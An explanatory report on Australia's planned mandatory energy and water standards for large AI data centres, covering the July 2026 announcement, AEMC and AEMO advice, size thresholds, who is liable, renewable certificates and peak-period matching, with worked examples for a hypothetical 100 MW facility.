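# Australia's planned mandatory energy and water standards for large AI data centres

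## What Australia announced and why

Australia's federal government plans to set legally binding standards for energy and water use by large data centres. Data centres house computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, and artificial intelligence (AI) needs a lot of this computing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026.

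In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), Albanese promised "a legal obligation for the next generation of large-scale data centres". Operators would have to "underwrite new power supply", usually by signing a long-term purchase contract that helps someone else finance a generator. They would also have to pay "their full share of grid connection" and supply the grid with "at least as much energy" as they draw from it, which Albanese shortened to "net-generators, not net-users". The new supply would have to be renewable and backed by "firming", which is capacity such as batteries, pumped hydro or gas turbines for the hours when wind and solar fall short. Operators would also have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra pipes and plant. A media release of the same day, the Albanese Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), adds a duty missing from the speech, that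 large data centres would "reduce power when needed to strengthen the grid".

The term "net generator" is imprecise. Few data centres have room for a wind or solar farm on site, so most would comply by paying for generation elsewhere. That energy would enter the grid at a different place and time from the data centre's own use.

As of December 2026, none of these promises is law, and the plan binds no operator until Parliament passes an Act. Albanese said the government would "aim to bring the legislation to Parliament early next year". Several related documents differ in legal force. Some contain advice to ministers, while others are requests to change the electricity market's rules, which have no effect until the rule-maker agrees. New South Wales also has its own bill.

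### What a large data centre is

Most of a data centre's electricity goes to servers, storage and networking equipment, and to the cooling that removes their heat. If the power fails, batteries supply the first moments, and backup generators, mostly diesel or gas, take over if the failure lasts longer. Many operators aim for 99.999 per cent availability, or no more than five minutes and 15 seconds of downtime a year, according to the AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), the market rule-maker's advice to energy ministers. This makes it hard to ask them to pause when power runs short.

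The AEMC sorts the industry by who controls the computing. A bank or government agency may run an enterprise data centre for its own work. Co-location companies such as NEXTDC and Equinix rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Hyperscale operators such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the building and the servers inside it, and the AEMC expects them to grow fastest. No federal law yet defines how big a data centre must be to count as large.

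A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount it uses over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 MWh. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. Albanese's promise of "at least as much energy" concerns megawatt-hours, so a solar farm's output over a year can meet it even though the farm produces nothing at night. Whether the grid can supply a data centre on a still winter evening depends on how many megawatts are available at that moment.

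The example facility is a hypothetical data centre with a 100 MW grid connection and an average draw of 70 MW. It uses 613,200 MWh a year (70 MW × 8,760 hours).

AI pushes sites towards that size and beyond. To train a model, a developer runs large numbers of specialised chips together, often for weeks, and keeping them in one place helps them exchange data quickly. Answering users' requests afterwards takes more computing. *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026), from AEMO, the body that runs the power system, counts about 165 data centres in the main grid. Together they used roughly 5 TWh in the financial year to June 2026, an average draw of about 3.5 MW each. AEMO also counts 225 projects in development with a combined capacity of 67 GW, or around 300 MW each. Existing sites draw about 27 per cent of their connection capacity on average, which implies a typical connection of some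 13 MW. Measured by capacity, the proposed sites are therefore more than twenty times larger on average.

### Who runs the electricity system

The main grid is the National Electricity Market (NEM), the linked network and wholesale market of eastern and southern Australia. Western Australia and the Northern Territory have separate systems, which is one reason changing the NEM's rules alone cannot create a national standard.

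Three bodies share the work of running the NEM. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the market's rules and advises ministers. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) balances supply and demand minute by minute and forecasts demand decades ahead. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) enforces the rules. The Energy and Climate Change Ministerial Council sits above all three and brings together federal, state and territory energy ministers, with New Zealand also taking part.

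Ministers who want a new market rule ordinarily ask the AEMC to make it. Changing the National Electricity Law, on which the rules are based, requires a bill in the South Australian Parliament. The federal Parliament can also pass its own legislation, which is the route Albanese announced. States and territories keep their planning and approval powers, and the prime minister and the state and territory leaders can settle who does what in National Cabinet. Albanese argued for one national standard because the location, energy and water duties cut across "every level of government and their overlapping powers".

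### From voluntary expectations to a planned law

Four months before the speech, the government had asked developers to do much the same things voluntarily. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) covers the national interest, the energy transition, water, jobs and skills, and research and local capability. On energy, it asks developers to offset what they use by adding clean generation, storage or both, to pay for their part of the network and to be more flexible about when they draw power. On water, it favours efficient cooling, non-drinking water and regular reporting. The expectations apply to new or expanded developments, but not to small "edge" sites or enterprise data centres on a company's own premises.

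Federal regulators would prioritise proposals that closely matched the March expectations, but not energy-intensive proposals that did not. The law firm HWL Ebsworth noted in *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* (2026) that the document is not legally binding. A developer whose project needed little from federal regulators presumably had little to lose by ignoring it. The July plan would replace this incentive with a duty, and would also require more on energy. Storage alone could satisfy the March wording, but it could not make a data centre a net generator, because a battery puts back less energy than it takes in.

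The main steps so far, with the standing of each:

- 23 March 2026: The federal government publishes its voluntary Expectations.
- 8 May: Energy ministers, except Queensland's, agree that data centres should invest in additional renewable generation and firming "to fully offset their electricity demand", in the words of the communique that Renew Economy quoted. They ask the AEMC how to require it.
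- 15 July: Albanese announces mandatory standards. An Office of AI opens in the prime minister's department the same day to design them.
- 22 July: The AEMC receives a request from the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, to change the market's rules, as its AEMC (2026) page records. AEMO submits its own request that month, *Operational integration and visibility of large inverter based loads* (2026), so that it can see more of what large data centres are doing.
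- 28 July: Energy ministers decide to develop rules that treat data centres as market participants, over objections from Queensland and the Northern Territory, as Argus reported in *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026).
- 5 August: The AEMC's advice becomes public, with certificates for new renewable generation and contracts for firm capacity at its centre. Bowen's two requests on network costs also appear, and New South Wales introduces a bill to control large users' access to its grid. Mallesons, in *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026), put the usual time for deciding a rule request at six to 12 months.
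- 20 August: The House of Representatives passes a resolution appointing a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).
- August: New South Wales releases details of the connections that data centre developers want. Hannam (2026), in *Hefty network fees discussed as state government reveals massive scale*, reported on the 24th that some would become the state's largest single electrical loads.
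- 26 August: National Cabinet (2026) backs consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use, which the Commonwealth "intends to legislate" in early 2027. The communique does not specify renewable energy, and the law firm Clayton Utz, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, reads the outcome as a federal concession to Queensland and the Northern Territory.
- September: The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet seeks public comment on proposed requirements in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026). By the 18th, Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, was reporting doubts about whether the government would still insist on wind and solar.
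- 22 September: Victoria announces its own framework, under which operators must secure their own renewable supply, according to Enerdata's *Victoria state (Australia) tightens rules for data centre development* (2026).
- October: Bowen proposes a rule under which data centres without enough firm power could face disconnection, as Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* on the 29th.

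The federal bill is the next large step, and its text will decide how much of the July promise survives.

### How much electricity data centres use

The widely cited figures for data centres' electricity demand were out of date within weeks of the plan's appearance. *Australia's data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (PV Tech, 2026) gave data centres' share of NEM demand as about 2 per cent at the time and possibly 10 per cent by 2050. The AEMC's July advice cited a 2025 forecast of about 12 per cent by 2040, which AEMO had commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics. AEMO's new ten-year outlook, published on 25 August, puts the present share at about 3 per cent and forecasts 7.8 per cent by the 2030 financial year and 13 per cent by 2036.

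The percentages differ partly because they are shares of different totals. The 10 per cent figure comes from AEMO's long-term plan of June 2026 and is a share of "underlying" demand, which includes the power that homes and businesses use from their own rooftop panels. The August figures are shares of "operational" consumption, roughly what the grid delivers. That total is smaller, so the same data centres make up a larger share of it. W.Media, in *AEMO* (2026), put current underlying consumption at 205 TWh. Data centres' 5 TWh is about 2.4 per cent of that, close to the older figure.

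The rest is a real increase in forecast demand. Oxford Economics Australia's *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), prepared jointly with AEMO, forecasts demand 31 per cent higher in 2030 and 47 per cent higher in 2036 than the 2025 edition did. The June plan drew on the 2025 edition, which is why AEMO published such different forecasts in one winter. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported that AEMO had previously not expected data centres to use so much until after 2050. That can be true only of their share of electricity use, not the amount. Ten per cent of the roughly 390 TWh in the June plan's 2050 projection is 39 TWh, more than the 34 TWh that AEMO now expects in 2036.

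Oxford Economics Australia gives three scenarios for the NEM. The last column converts annual energy into an average draw.

| Scenario | 2030 (TWh) | 2036 (TWh) | Average draw in 2036 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Growth | 10.5 | 15.1 | 1.7 |
| Step Change (central) | 15.5 | 33.7 | 3.8 |
| Accelerated Transition | 20.1 | 52.5 | 6.0 |

Even the lowest projection has data centres' electricity use tripling from today's 5.1 TWh by 2036. The size of the increase is much less certain, since the highest projection for 2036 is three and a half times the lowest. The modellers also have little data for some of their inputs. For example, they estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of present capacity may serve customers overseas, but public data on this are very limited.

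The growth will be uneven across the states. New South Wales accounted for 66 per cent of data centre demand in the year to June 2026 and Victoria for 30 per cent. Oxford Economics Australia expects data centres to use about 19 per cent of grid electricity in those two states by 2036. Queensland accounts for about 1 per cent of current demand, which may help explain why its government sees the problem differently.

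### Why connection requests overstate real use

Nobody expects all 225 projects in development to run at full capacity all year, but if they did, they would use about 587 TWh, nearly three times current annual consumption in the National Electricity Market (NEM).

Many of the projects will never be built. Of those in development in AEMO's 2025 forecast, 36 per cent had been cancelled a year later. *AEMO predicts seven-fold rise in data centre power use over next decade* (iTnews, 2026) put the proportion at more than 40 per cent, including projects that had slipped backwards in the connection process. Some requests are also duplicates, because several developers may each seek a connection in the hope of winning the same customer, and only one will need it. *Improving cost recovery arrangements in the National Electricity Market* (Bowen, 2026) argued that data centres are unusually prone to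 this because they need little land for the power they use and applications are relatively easy to lodge.

The data centres that do open draw much less power than their connections allow. Developers ask for the most they might ever need, then fill the building over years as customers arrive. AEMO allows five to ten years for a site to reach its mature load. The example facility draws 70 per cent of its connection capacity, well above today's average of 27 per cent, so it represents a mature and busy site.

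If 36 per cent of the 67 GW is cancelled and the rest runs at today's 27 per cent utilisation, the remaining projects would still use about 100 TWh a year, three times AEMO's central forecast for all data centres in 2036. The forecast must therefore also be based on many more withdrawals, later openings, or both. Oxford Economics Australia now estimates each prospective project's probability of going ahead from what happened to similar requests between 2025 and 2026. One year of changes is limited evidence for a forecast that has to guide decades of investment, and the consultancy expects the method to improve as it collects more data.

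### The government's reasons for acting

Uncertain demand is part of the problem the standards are meant to solve. A duty to match consumption with new generation adjusts to actual demand, at least in principle, because a data centre that never opens has no consumption to match. But network companies must start building transmission lines years before the load arrives. Bowen wrote that Transgrid, the New South Wales transmission company, was in advanced talks to connect 8 GW of data centres in Western Sydney, in a state whose average demand is between 7.5 and 10 GW. Expected data centre growth had already brought forward the need for one project, Sydney Ring South, by three years, at an extra cost of about A$1 billion in present-value terms. Under the present rules, households and other businesses can end up paying for much of this spending, even if the data centres are never built.

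The AEMC also warned ministers that, as Australia replaces its coal-fired power stations with wind, solar and storage, badly coordinated data centre growth could raise wholesale prices and emissions and put pressure on reliability. Its *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way* (2026) quotes the commission's chair, Anna Collyer, as saying that "this growth must not leave other consumers worse off". The AEMC saw an opportunity too, because developers of wind and solar farms need large customers with long contracts to obtain finance.

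In *Reliability can be maintained with timely investment as demand grows* (2026), AEMO found that electricity supply can stay reliable over the coming decade if investment arrives in time. It expects data centres to be only the third-largest group of grid customers in 2036, behind other businesses at 39 per cent and large industrial plants at 21 per cent. Bowen acknowledged that new customers help pay for the existing network, but he thinks they should still pay for the additions they make necessary.

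Albanese argued mainly that Australia should set the standards before AI companies build, because they need its land and power and it will have much less bargaining strength afterwards. He said the country could not reopen the question "after companies have built whatever they want, wherever they want". The government still wants them to build, and its consultation paper describes data centre investment as essential to national security and productivity.

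Oxford Economics Australia forecasts that most of the growth in demand before 2030 will come from existing data centres filling up and from likely expansions of existing sites. New data centres become the main source of growth only after that. Albanese promised obligations for "the next generation" of data centres. If the law covers only new sites, it will miss much of the extra demand this decade.

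## Which data centres are covered and who must comply

Neither "large" nor "next generation" has a legal definition yet, so developers cannot be sure which projects the standards will bind. The September consultation paper does propose size thresholds. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) reported that sites below 30 MW would be exempt and sites between 30 and 100 MW would have to meet baseline energy and water requirements. Sites above 100 MW would have further duties on community engagement and workforce development. Those duties would also apply to a company whose data centres total 150 MW.

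The important limit for the energy and water duties that Albanese announced in July is 30 MW, though it could change before the bill reaches Parliament.

### What each size limit would catch

The AEMC also uses 30 MW and 100 MW in its draft technical standards from March 2026. The standards cover equipment that draws power through electronic converters, as data centres do, and include a requirement to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. Such a load currently counts as large at 5 MW or more. The AEMC wants to raise that threshold to 30 MW so that the stricter requirements apply only to the loads most likely to affect power system security.

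Under the draft, network companies would have discretion over sites between 30 and 100 MW. Sites above 100 MW, and data centres of any size that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network, would automatically have to meet every standard. The AEMC planned to publish the final rule in October 2026. In its July advice to ministers, it suggested the same tiers as a starting point for deciding which data centres must register with AEMO.

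New South Wales has reportedly chosen a much lower limit of 5 MW for its own bill on large electricity users. The table compares the three figures with AEMO's average connection sizes, which are about 13 MW for existing sites and 300 MW for proposed ones.

| Limit | Where it appears | Average existing site | Average proposed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | Present technical standards; New South Wales bill | Caught | Caught |
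| 30 MW | AEMC draft standards; federal consultation paper | Not caught | Caught |
| 100 MW | Upper tier of both | Not caught | Caught |

A few very large projects may be raising the 300 MW average, so the table does not show what share of proposals would exceed each threshold. It does suggest that a 30 MW threshold would exempt most of today's industry, even if the law applied to existing sites.

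The result also depends on what the megawatts measure. The average existing site draws about 3.5 MW, so a 5 MW limit would cover it if based on connection size but not if based on actual use. For registration, the AEMC refers to an "import" threshold, which applies to the power a data centre can take from the grid. A developer could stay below such a limit by generating some power on site. A capacity limit would also give developers a reason to request smaller connections. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth describes a New South Wales proposal to charge fees per megawatt, which would give them the same incentive.

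The example facility, with its 100 MW connection, would have to meet the energy and water requirements. It would also have to meet the community and workforce duties if the upper tier starts at 100 MW rather than just above it.

Any threshold also gives developers a reason to build just below it. A company could own five separate 29 MW data centres, each under the 30 MW site limit, and their combined 145 MW would still be under the 150 MW limit for its portfolio. Running at 70 per cent of capacity, they would use about 889,000 MWh a year, 45 per cent more than the example facility. To close this gap, the bill would have to treat neighbouring buildings under common ownership as one site, or set a lower portfolio limit. The AEMC lists the treatment of portfolios among its unresolved questions.

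### Which types of data centre count

The government's descriptions of which data centres are covered differ. On its Office of AI page, PM&C promises mandatory requirements for "large AI data centres", but its consultation paper sets out requirements for "large data centres" in general and puts AI training under a separate heading. The broader wording would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check the size of a grid connection far more easily than what thousands of servers are computing. It would also cover large sites that mostly store files or run ordinary business software.

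The mandatory standards might exempt enterprise data centres. The March Expectations exempt those on a company's own premises, and Clayton Utz expects the mandatory standards to exclude enterprise data centres too. But the AEMC's measures could apply to every type of grid-connected data centre above a certain size. A bank with a 40 MW data centre at its headquarters would have to comply under the AEMC's approach, but not if enterprise data centres were exempt.

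### Who controls the computing

The AEMC's three business models matter because the party that must comply may not control how much electricity the servers use.

At an enterprise site, one organisation usually controls both the facility and the computing. It could reschedule some internal work, but critical services such as payments often have to run continuously. A hyperscale company also controls both, and it has more freedom to delay jobs such as AI training or processing large batches of data. The AEMC rates the ability to shift demand as moderate for hyperscale companies and low for enterprise sites.

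A co-location provider cannot pause the work on its customers' servers, so the AEMC also rates its flexibility as low. These providers make up a significant part of the existing Australian market.

Mallesons describes "neoclouds", companies that rent data centre space and sell access to AI computing there. An AI developer might buy computing from a neocloud that rents space from a co-location provider. The developer's decisions would drive the electricity use, but the provider would have the grid connection.

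### Why the AEMC would make the owner liable

The AEMC recommends making the data centre's owner responsible for both the renewable energy and the firming obligations. It calls this a "simple and enforceable foundation for compliance". The regulator would deal with one party for each site and would not have to divide the electricity among changing tenants. The owner could still pay a retailer, generator or other company to meet these obligations, but would remain liable if that company failed to do so.

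A co-location provider would therefore be liable for electricity use it does not control. The AEMC expects providers to deal with this in their contracts with tenants, which would have to settle who pays for renewable energy certificates and firm supply. The contracts would probably also need to make tenants forecast their use, since the AEMC wants owners to show in advance that their contracts cover the expected load. An owner that wanted credit for being able to cut demand would also need tenants' permission to reduce their power.

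Tenants could lose grid power if the owner failed to comply. Under the AEMC's firming proposal, an owner that did not fix a shortfall in its contracts would face a civil penalty, and its data centre would go on a list for early disconnection when the grid ran short. Even a tenant that had paid its full share could then have to rely on the site's backup supply.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the AI company Anthropic reportedly plans to spend up to US$15 billion on 1.4 GW of capacity from Australian data centres. At 70 per cent of that capacity, its computing would use about 8.6 TWh a year, more than all the data centres in the NEM use now. Under the AEMC's approach, the obligations would fall on the buildings' owners, and Anthropic would presumably pay through its contracts with them.

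Lawyers still regard the question of who must comply as open. In *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*, Reid, Solia and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the obligations would fall on the owner, the operator or "someone else in the supply chain". The AEMC's recommendation is only advice, and the AEMC lists how to define the liable party for the firming obligation as an unresolved question.

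The term "owner" is also ambiguous. One company may own the land and building while another runs the data centre, and the AEMC notes that some enterprises lease their facilities. Making the landlord liable would regulate a company that might know little about electricity markets. If the operator were liable instead, the regulator would need a reliable way to identify it and track any changes of operator.

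Reid and colleagues see a similar difficulty where a data centre shares a site with another company's solar farm or battery. The two companies need to know which of them must ensure that enough new generation and firm capacity is built and kept running. That depends partly on who controls the equipment and on the terms of the grid connection. Even so, Reid and colleagues advise developers to plan for the owner being liable.

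### New sites, existing sites and expansions

The AEMC offers a fairly clear test for which data centres are "next generation". Its renewable energy obligation would apply to owners of data centres "that connect to the grid after the legislation commences". Parliament could choose a different cut-off, such as the date a project receives planning approval or signs its connection agreement. Either could exempt projects that had reached that stage but were not yet connected.

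The AEMC advises against imposing the obligations on existing data centres. Owners signed their leases and power contracts under the old rules, and industry representatives told the commission that uncertain regulation could make Australia less attractive to investors. To impose the obligations retrospectively, ministers would probably also have to change the National Electricity Law, because changing the market's rules might not be enough.

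The exemption could cover a lot of electricity. If existing data centres in the NEM increased their use to 70 per cent of their connection capacity, like the example facility, their annual consumption would rise from about 5 TWh to 13 TWh without any new connections. The exemption would also favour owners with spare capacity, who could take on customers without the costs a new competitor would face.

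Expansions are harder to classify. The March Expectations cover them, which gives the government a precedent. If an existing 25 MW data centre adds 40 MW, the law could treat the whole 65 MW site as large, or only the addition, or neither. Counting only the addition would cover new demand while avoiding the retrospective duties the AEMC objected to, but it would require separate metering or some other way to divide the site's consumption.

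For data centres already subject to the obligations, the AEMC says the renewable energy obligation would rise each year with actual consumption. The owner would also have to submit its firming contracts for reassessment if the load increased by more than a set percentage, whether through planned growth or because a co-location provider had signed a new customer. The AEMC has not proposed that percentage.

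### Projects already under way

A project in the connection queue would come under the AEMC's test if it connected after the law began, even if its owner had bought the land, got planning approval and ordered equipment years earlier. Any contracts the owner had signed with existing wind or solar farms would not count as new generation.

The problem is worse because renewable projects take longer to build than data centres, so the AEMC suggests a transition. In the first year or more, owners could use certificates from existing generators to meet some or all of the obligation, and the share from new generators would then increase. Owners might also be able to postpone part of the obligation. If the example facility had to match all its consumption and postponed its first year, it would owe certificates for 1,226,400 MWh at the end of the second year (2 × 613,200 MWh).

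Some developers may have to accept similar duties before any law exists. In a note on the August reforms, Greatest Good predicts that network companies will soon start controlling connections in line with the proposals. Clayton Utz reports that this has already begun in New South Wales, where the state's transmission company has made several of the proposed obligations a condition of connecting to its grid. A connection agreement could therefore bind a developer there even if Parliament later exempted the project from the Act.

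Reid and colleagues consider transitional rules and "grandfathering" critical. Grandfathering lets projects that began under old rules continue under them. They also expect developers to seek contract terms that let them pass on the cost of changes in the law. Customers would pay more under such terms.

### Extra conditions for AI training

The consultation paper also proposes conditions for companies that train AI models in Australia, covering security and safety, investment in local skills and research, and support for writers, artists, musicians and journalists. Mills reported that developers of the most advanced models could have to tell Australian authorities about certain AI incidents. Albanese has promised that creators will control how their work is used in AI training and at what price, but Gilbert + Tobin noted he did not say which licensing system would achieve this. These conditions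 concern how a company develops its models, so they would presumably apply to the AI developer even when it rents space in someone else's data centre.

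## Matching electricity use with new renewable generation

The government's test compares the energy a data centre draws from the grid over a period such as a year with the energy that generators supported by its owner feed into the grid. A data centre can therefore be a "net generator" without a power station. The example facility passes if its owner pays for wind or solar farms that produce 613,200 MWh a year, the same amount the facility draws.

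Paying for new renewable generation does not change the electricity that reaches the servers, because power from every generator mixes in the grid. On a windless night, the facility would run largely on coal, gas, hydro and stored energy. The owner can only affect how much renewable generation developers build. The government therefore needs a way to record which generation each owner has paid for and to stop two customers from claiming the same megawatt-hour.

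The AEMC recommends using certificates. Energy ministers took up the idea on 28 July and decided that data centres should offset their demand with additional renewable generation in their own state or territory, with a guarantee-of-origin scheme to track compliance, according to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*. Bowen outlined the same approach at the National Press Club, as TaiyangNews reported in *Australia Details RE Framework For AI Data Centers* (2026). The detailed design is still only advice, and Parliament could choose a looser rule.

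### How the certificates work

A Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin (REGO) certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and records where and when it was generated. The Clean Energy Regulator, the federal body that runs Australia's renewable certificate schemes, issues the certificates. A wind farm can sell a certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer can then surrender it to the regulator, after which nobody can use it again.

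Certificates give the wind farm a second source of income. Suppose a developer needs A$80 per MWh to repay lenders and investors but expects to earn only A$65 from selling the electricity. The developer will not build unless certificates bring in the other A$15. The AEMC has found that new renewable projects may face such a gap, and it expects demand from data centres to narrow it, if only slightly. If only certificates from new generators count, their price should rise until enough projects become worth building.

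The REGO scheme opened on 3 November 2025, and the regulator approved the first certificates in April 2026, according to *Powering the digital economy* (2026), a proposal from the Clean Energy Council, the renewable industry's main representative body. The market firm CORE Markets, in *How data centre demand could reshape Australia's renewable energy certificate market* (2026), described the scheme as live but "yet to see a trade". The Australian Energy Council, which represents electricity generators and retailers, wrote in *Will data centres give REGOs life?* (2026) that only one company, Ecovantage, had registered any certificates by August and that there had been little reason to produce them. Participation is voluntary, so a duty on data centres would create the first compulsory buyers.

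Most of Australia's renewable certificates are still large-scale generation certificates (LGCs), an older kind that also represents one megawatt-hour each. Electricity retailers and some large users must surrender LGCs each year under the federal Renewable Energy Target, which requires 33,000 GWh a year and ends on 31 December 2030. If every data centre had to match all its consumption, the industry would need about as many certificates in 2036 as the national target requires now, based on AEMO's central forecast. It would need fewer if the law exempted existing sites.

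### A year under the scheme

The regulator would first establish how much electricity a data centre used over the past year and convert this into a number of certificates. The AEMC prefers to measure use after the year ends because this avoids having to correct a forecast. It has not decided how to collect the figures, but it could use the existing national system for reporting greenhouse emissions and energy use.

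The example facility would owe 613,200 certificates for a full year at its normal load. It would owe fewer while filling up with customers. If it drew an average of 20 MW in its first year, for example, it would owe 175,200.

The owner could get the certificates through a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm, through its electricity retailer or on the open market. The AEMC considered requiring owners to contract with new generators or invest in them directly. Data centre companies objected that this would slow construction and significantly raise costs, particularly for smaller sites trying to match their demand exactly. Certificates avoid part of that problem because an owner can buy as many as it needs from several farms.

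The generating capacity behind those certificates depends on the technology's capacity factor, which is its average output as a share of its maximum. At a capacity factor of 35 per cent, each megawatt of wind capacity produces 3,066 MWh a year (8,760 hours × 0.35), so the example facility needs 200 MW. At 25 per cent, each megawatt of solar produces 2,190 MWh, so the facility needs 280 MW. Both figures are much larger than the facility's average draw of 70 MW because wind and solar farms spend most of the year below full output.

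Generation on the data centre's own side of its grid connection, or "behind the meter", would reduce the number of certificates the owner has to buy. Installing 10 MW of solar on site, again at a 25 per cent capacity factor, would produce 21,900 MWh a year and leave 591,300 certificates to buy, a reduction of less than 4 per cent.

After the owner surrendered its certificates, the Clean Energy Regulator would check that they came from eligible new generators and from the right periods of the day. If the owner had too few, it would pay a penalty for each missing certificate. The AEMC suggests a high penalty, "e.g. double the market price".

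At a market price of A$15, an owner that was 61,320 certificates short, a tenth of the example facility's total, would pay about A$1.8 million, double the A$0.9 million the certificates would have cost. The Renewable Energy Target has a fixed charge instead. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Large-scale renewable electricity* (2026) reports that buyers had paid A$368.7 million in still-refundable charges for 5.7 million LGCs they owed, or about A$65 each. A penalty of double the market price would be weaker than this whenever certificates cost less than A$32.50.

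A penalty tied to the market price also has no upper limit. If new wind and solar farms fell behind demand, owners would bid up the price and the penalty would rise with it. A fixed charge limits what anyone will pay, but owners may treat it as an ordinary expense, which the AEMC wants to avoid. The regulator also needs a reliable market price to double, and a scheme with few trades may not produce one in its first years.

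### Peak and off-peak matching

If owners only had to match their electricity use over a whole year, the 280 MW of solar would be enough for the example facility, even though solar produces nothing at night. The AEMC therefore recommends separate obligations for peak hours, off-peak hours and possibly a "shoulder" period between them. An owner would have to match the electricity it uses in peak hours with certificates for electricity generated in peak hours.

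If the peak lasts six hours each evening, a quarter of the example facility's consumption falls in those hours, because it draws a steady 70 MW. That is 153,300 MWh a year (70 MW × 6 hours × 365 days). A solar farm produces some power early in the evening in summer but very little in winter, so it cannot supply all these certificates alone.

A wind farm might meet the facility's needs both in the evening peak and at other times. If its output were spread evenly around the clock, 200 MW of wind would produce exactly what the facility needs, which is 153,300 MWh in the evening peak and 459,900 MWh in the remaining hours. Real wind output varies, so the owner might need more capacity or a mix of sites.

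The owner could also buy only the wind farm's evening certificates and get the other 459,900 from 210 MW of solar. The wind farm would sell its remaining certificates to somebody else. Solar farms would make daytime certificates plentiful, so evening ones would probably cost more. The AEMC intends this price difference, which would reward developers for building the generation the grid most needs in the evening.

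Batteries could help in two ways. The REGO scheme has admitted large-scale storage since it opened, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Large-scale renewable electricity*, so a battery charged with renewable energy might create its own evening certificates. The rules would have to specify whether certificates from storage count as new generation. The data centre's owner could also install a battery on site, charge it during the day and use it in the evening. To replace the example facility's whole evening draw, the battery would have to deliver 420 MWh a day. If it lost 15 per cent of the energy put into it, it would have to be charged with 494 MWh.

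The facility would then owe no evening certificates, but the total number it owes would rise from 613,200 to about 640,000, because the battery's losses add to its consumption. The AEMC says storage behind the meter would reduce an owner's obligations. In this example, the battery reduces only the evening obligation, which is likely to be the more expensive part.

### Why the AEMC rejected hourly matching

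The strictest rule would require data centres to match their electricity use in every hour of the year. The example facility would need 70 certificates from each of 8,760 hours, and the surplus from a windy hour could not make up for a calm one. Because each REGO records the time of generation, the regulator could check compliance in principle. The AEMC rejected the idea as "unnecessarily complex and costly" and warned that it would delay the policy.

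The simpler rule allows much more averaging. A surplus on a windy September evening could offset a shortage on a still July evening, because both fall in the same year's peak period. An owner could match all its evening consumption on paper while drawing on coal and gas through the winter week when supply is tightest. Certificates do not guarantee supply in such a week, so the AEMC proposes a separate duty to hold firm contracts.

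Hourly matching would show more accurately which generators support a data centre. It would also push owners to buy much more wind, solar and storage than they need on average, in a certificate market that has hardly begun to trade. The AEMC's compromise of peak and off-peak matching seems sensible as a first step, but it may not apply from the start. The AEMC leaves it out of its illustration of the scheme and says it "could be introduced over time". Until then, an owner could comply with solar alone.

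Reid and colleagues still treat the timing as open and mention weekly matching as another possibility. Some companies may need finer records whatever Parliament decides, because the drafters of the GHG Protocol, the international standard many companies use to calculate their emissions, have proposed hourly matching for claims about clean electricity. The Australian Energy Council's *The GHG Protocol* expects the final guidance to significantly affect the economics of renewable-powered data centres.

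Deciding where the generation must be located involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and cost. The energy ministers want it to be in the data centre's own state or territory, with an exception for those too small to host enough. The AEMC would prefer to let owners buy certificates wherever they are cheapest, though it accepts that states could set a local requirement. New South Wales has about two-thirds of current data centre demand, so a local requirement would concentrate new generation there. Reid and colleagues expect data centres to pass any extra cost on to customers unless they can absorb it in their margins.

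### If only 70 per cent had to be covered

The energy ministers asked how data centres could "fully offset" their demand, but the AEMC does not assume that every megawatt-hour they use needs to be matched by new generation. In theory, it would prefer to estimate how far each data centre leaves the grid short of supply and require the owner to cover its share of the shortfall. This would avoid building too much or too little generation, but it would require uncertain forecasts of supply and demand, and a way to divide the shortfall among data centres that might never open.

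A fixed percentage is easier to apply. As an illustration, the AEMC suggests that owners might have to cover 70 per cent of their load with additional renewables and firming. State governments might choose their own figures. Applied to certificates alone, the choice would have these effects on the example facility:

| | All consumption | 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates a year | 613,200 | 429,240 |
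| Of which evening peak | 153,300 | 107,310 |
| Wind capacity needed | 200 MW | 140 MW |
| Or solar capacity, ignoring time of day | 280 MW | 196 MW |

At 70 per cent, the facility would use 183,960 MWh a year more than its new generators produced, making it a net user, contrary to Albanese's promise. The owner could cover the difference by buying certificates from existing wind and solar farms, but this would add no energy to the grid.

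The argument for a lower percentage is that a higher one risks overbuilding, a concern industry representatives raised with the AEMC. They also worried that too many new projects would damage the finances of existing renewable generators. These concerns are more persuasive when developers are building plenty of generation than when supply is tight. An adjustable percentage would let governments respond to either situation, but each change would alter the expected demand for certificates and make it harder for developers to borrow against future sales.

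### Whether the generation is really additional

In the strict sense, generation is additional if nobody would have built it without the data centre. The regulator would find this very hard to prove, since it cannot observe what a developer would have done otherwise. The AEMC suggests instead that a project should count if it has not yet reached financial close, the point at which its funding is committed. The data centre's owner would not have to prove "that the new project was dependent on its investment".

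The milestone makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it also allows projects that would have gone ahead anyway to qualify. Suppose two 200 MW wind farms have not reached financial close. One already has enough income to satisfy its lenders, while the other needs an extra A$15 per MWh. Either could supply the example facility with the same 613,200 certificates. If the owner buys from the second farm and its developer then builds it, the purchase helps add new generation to the grid. The first farm would have been built anyway, so buying from it adds no generation to offset the data centre's demand.

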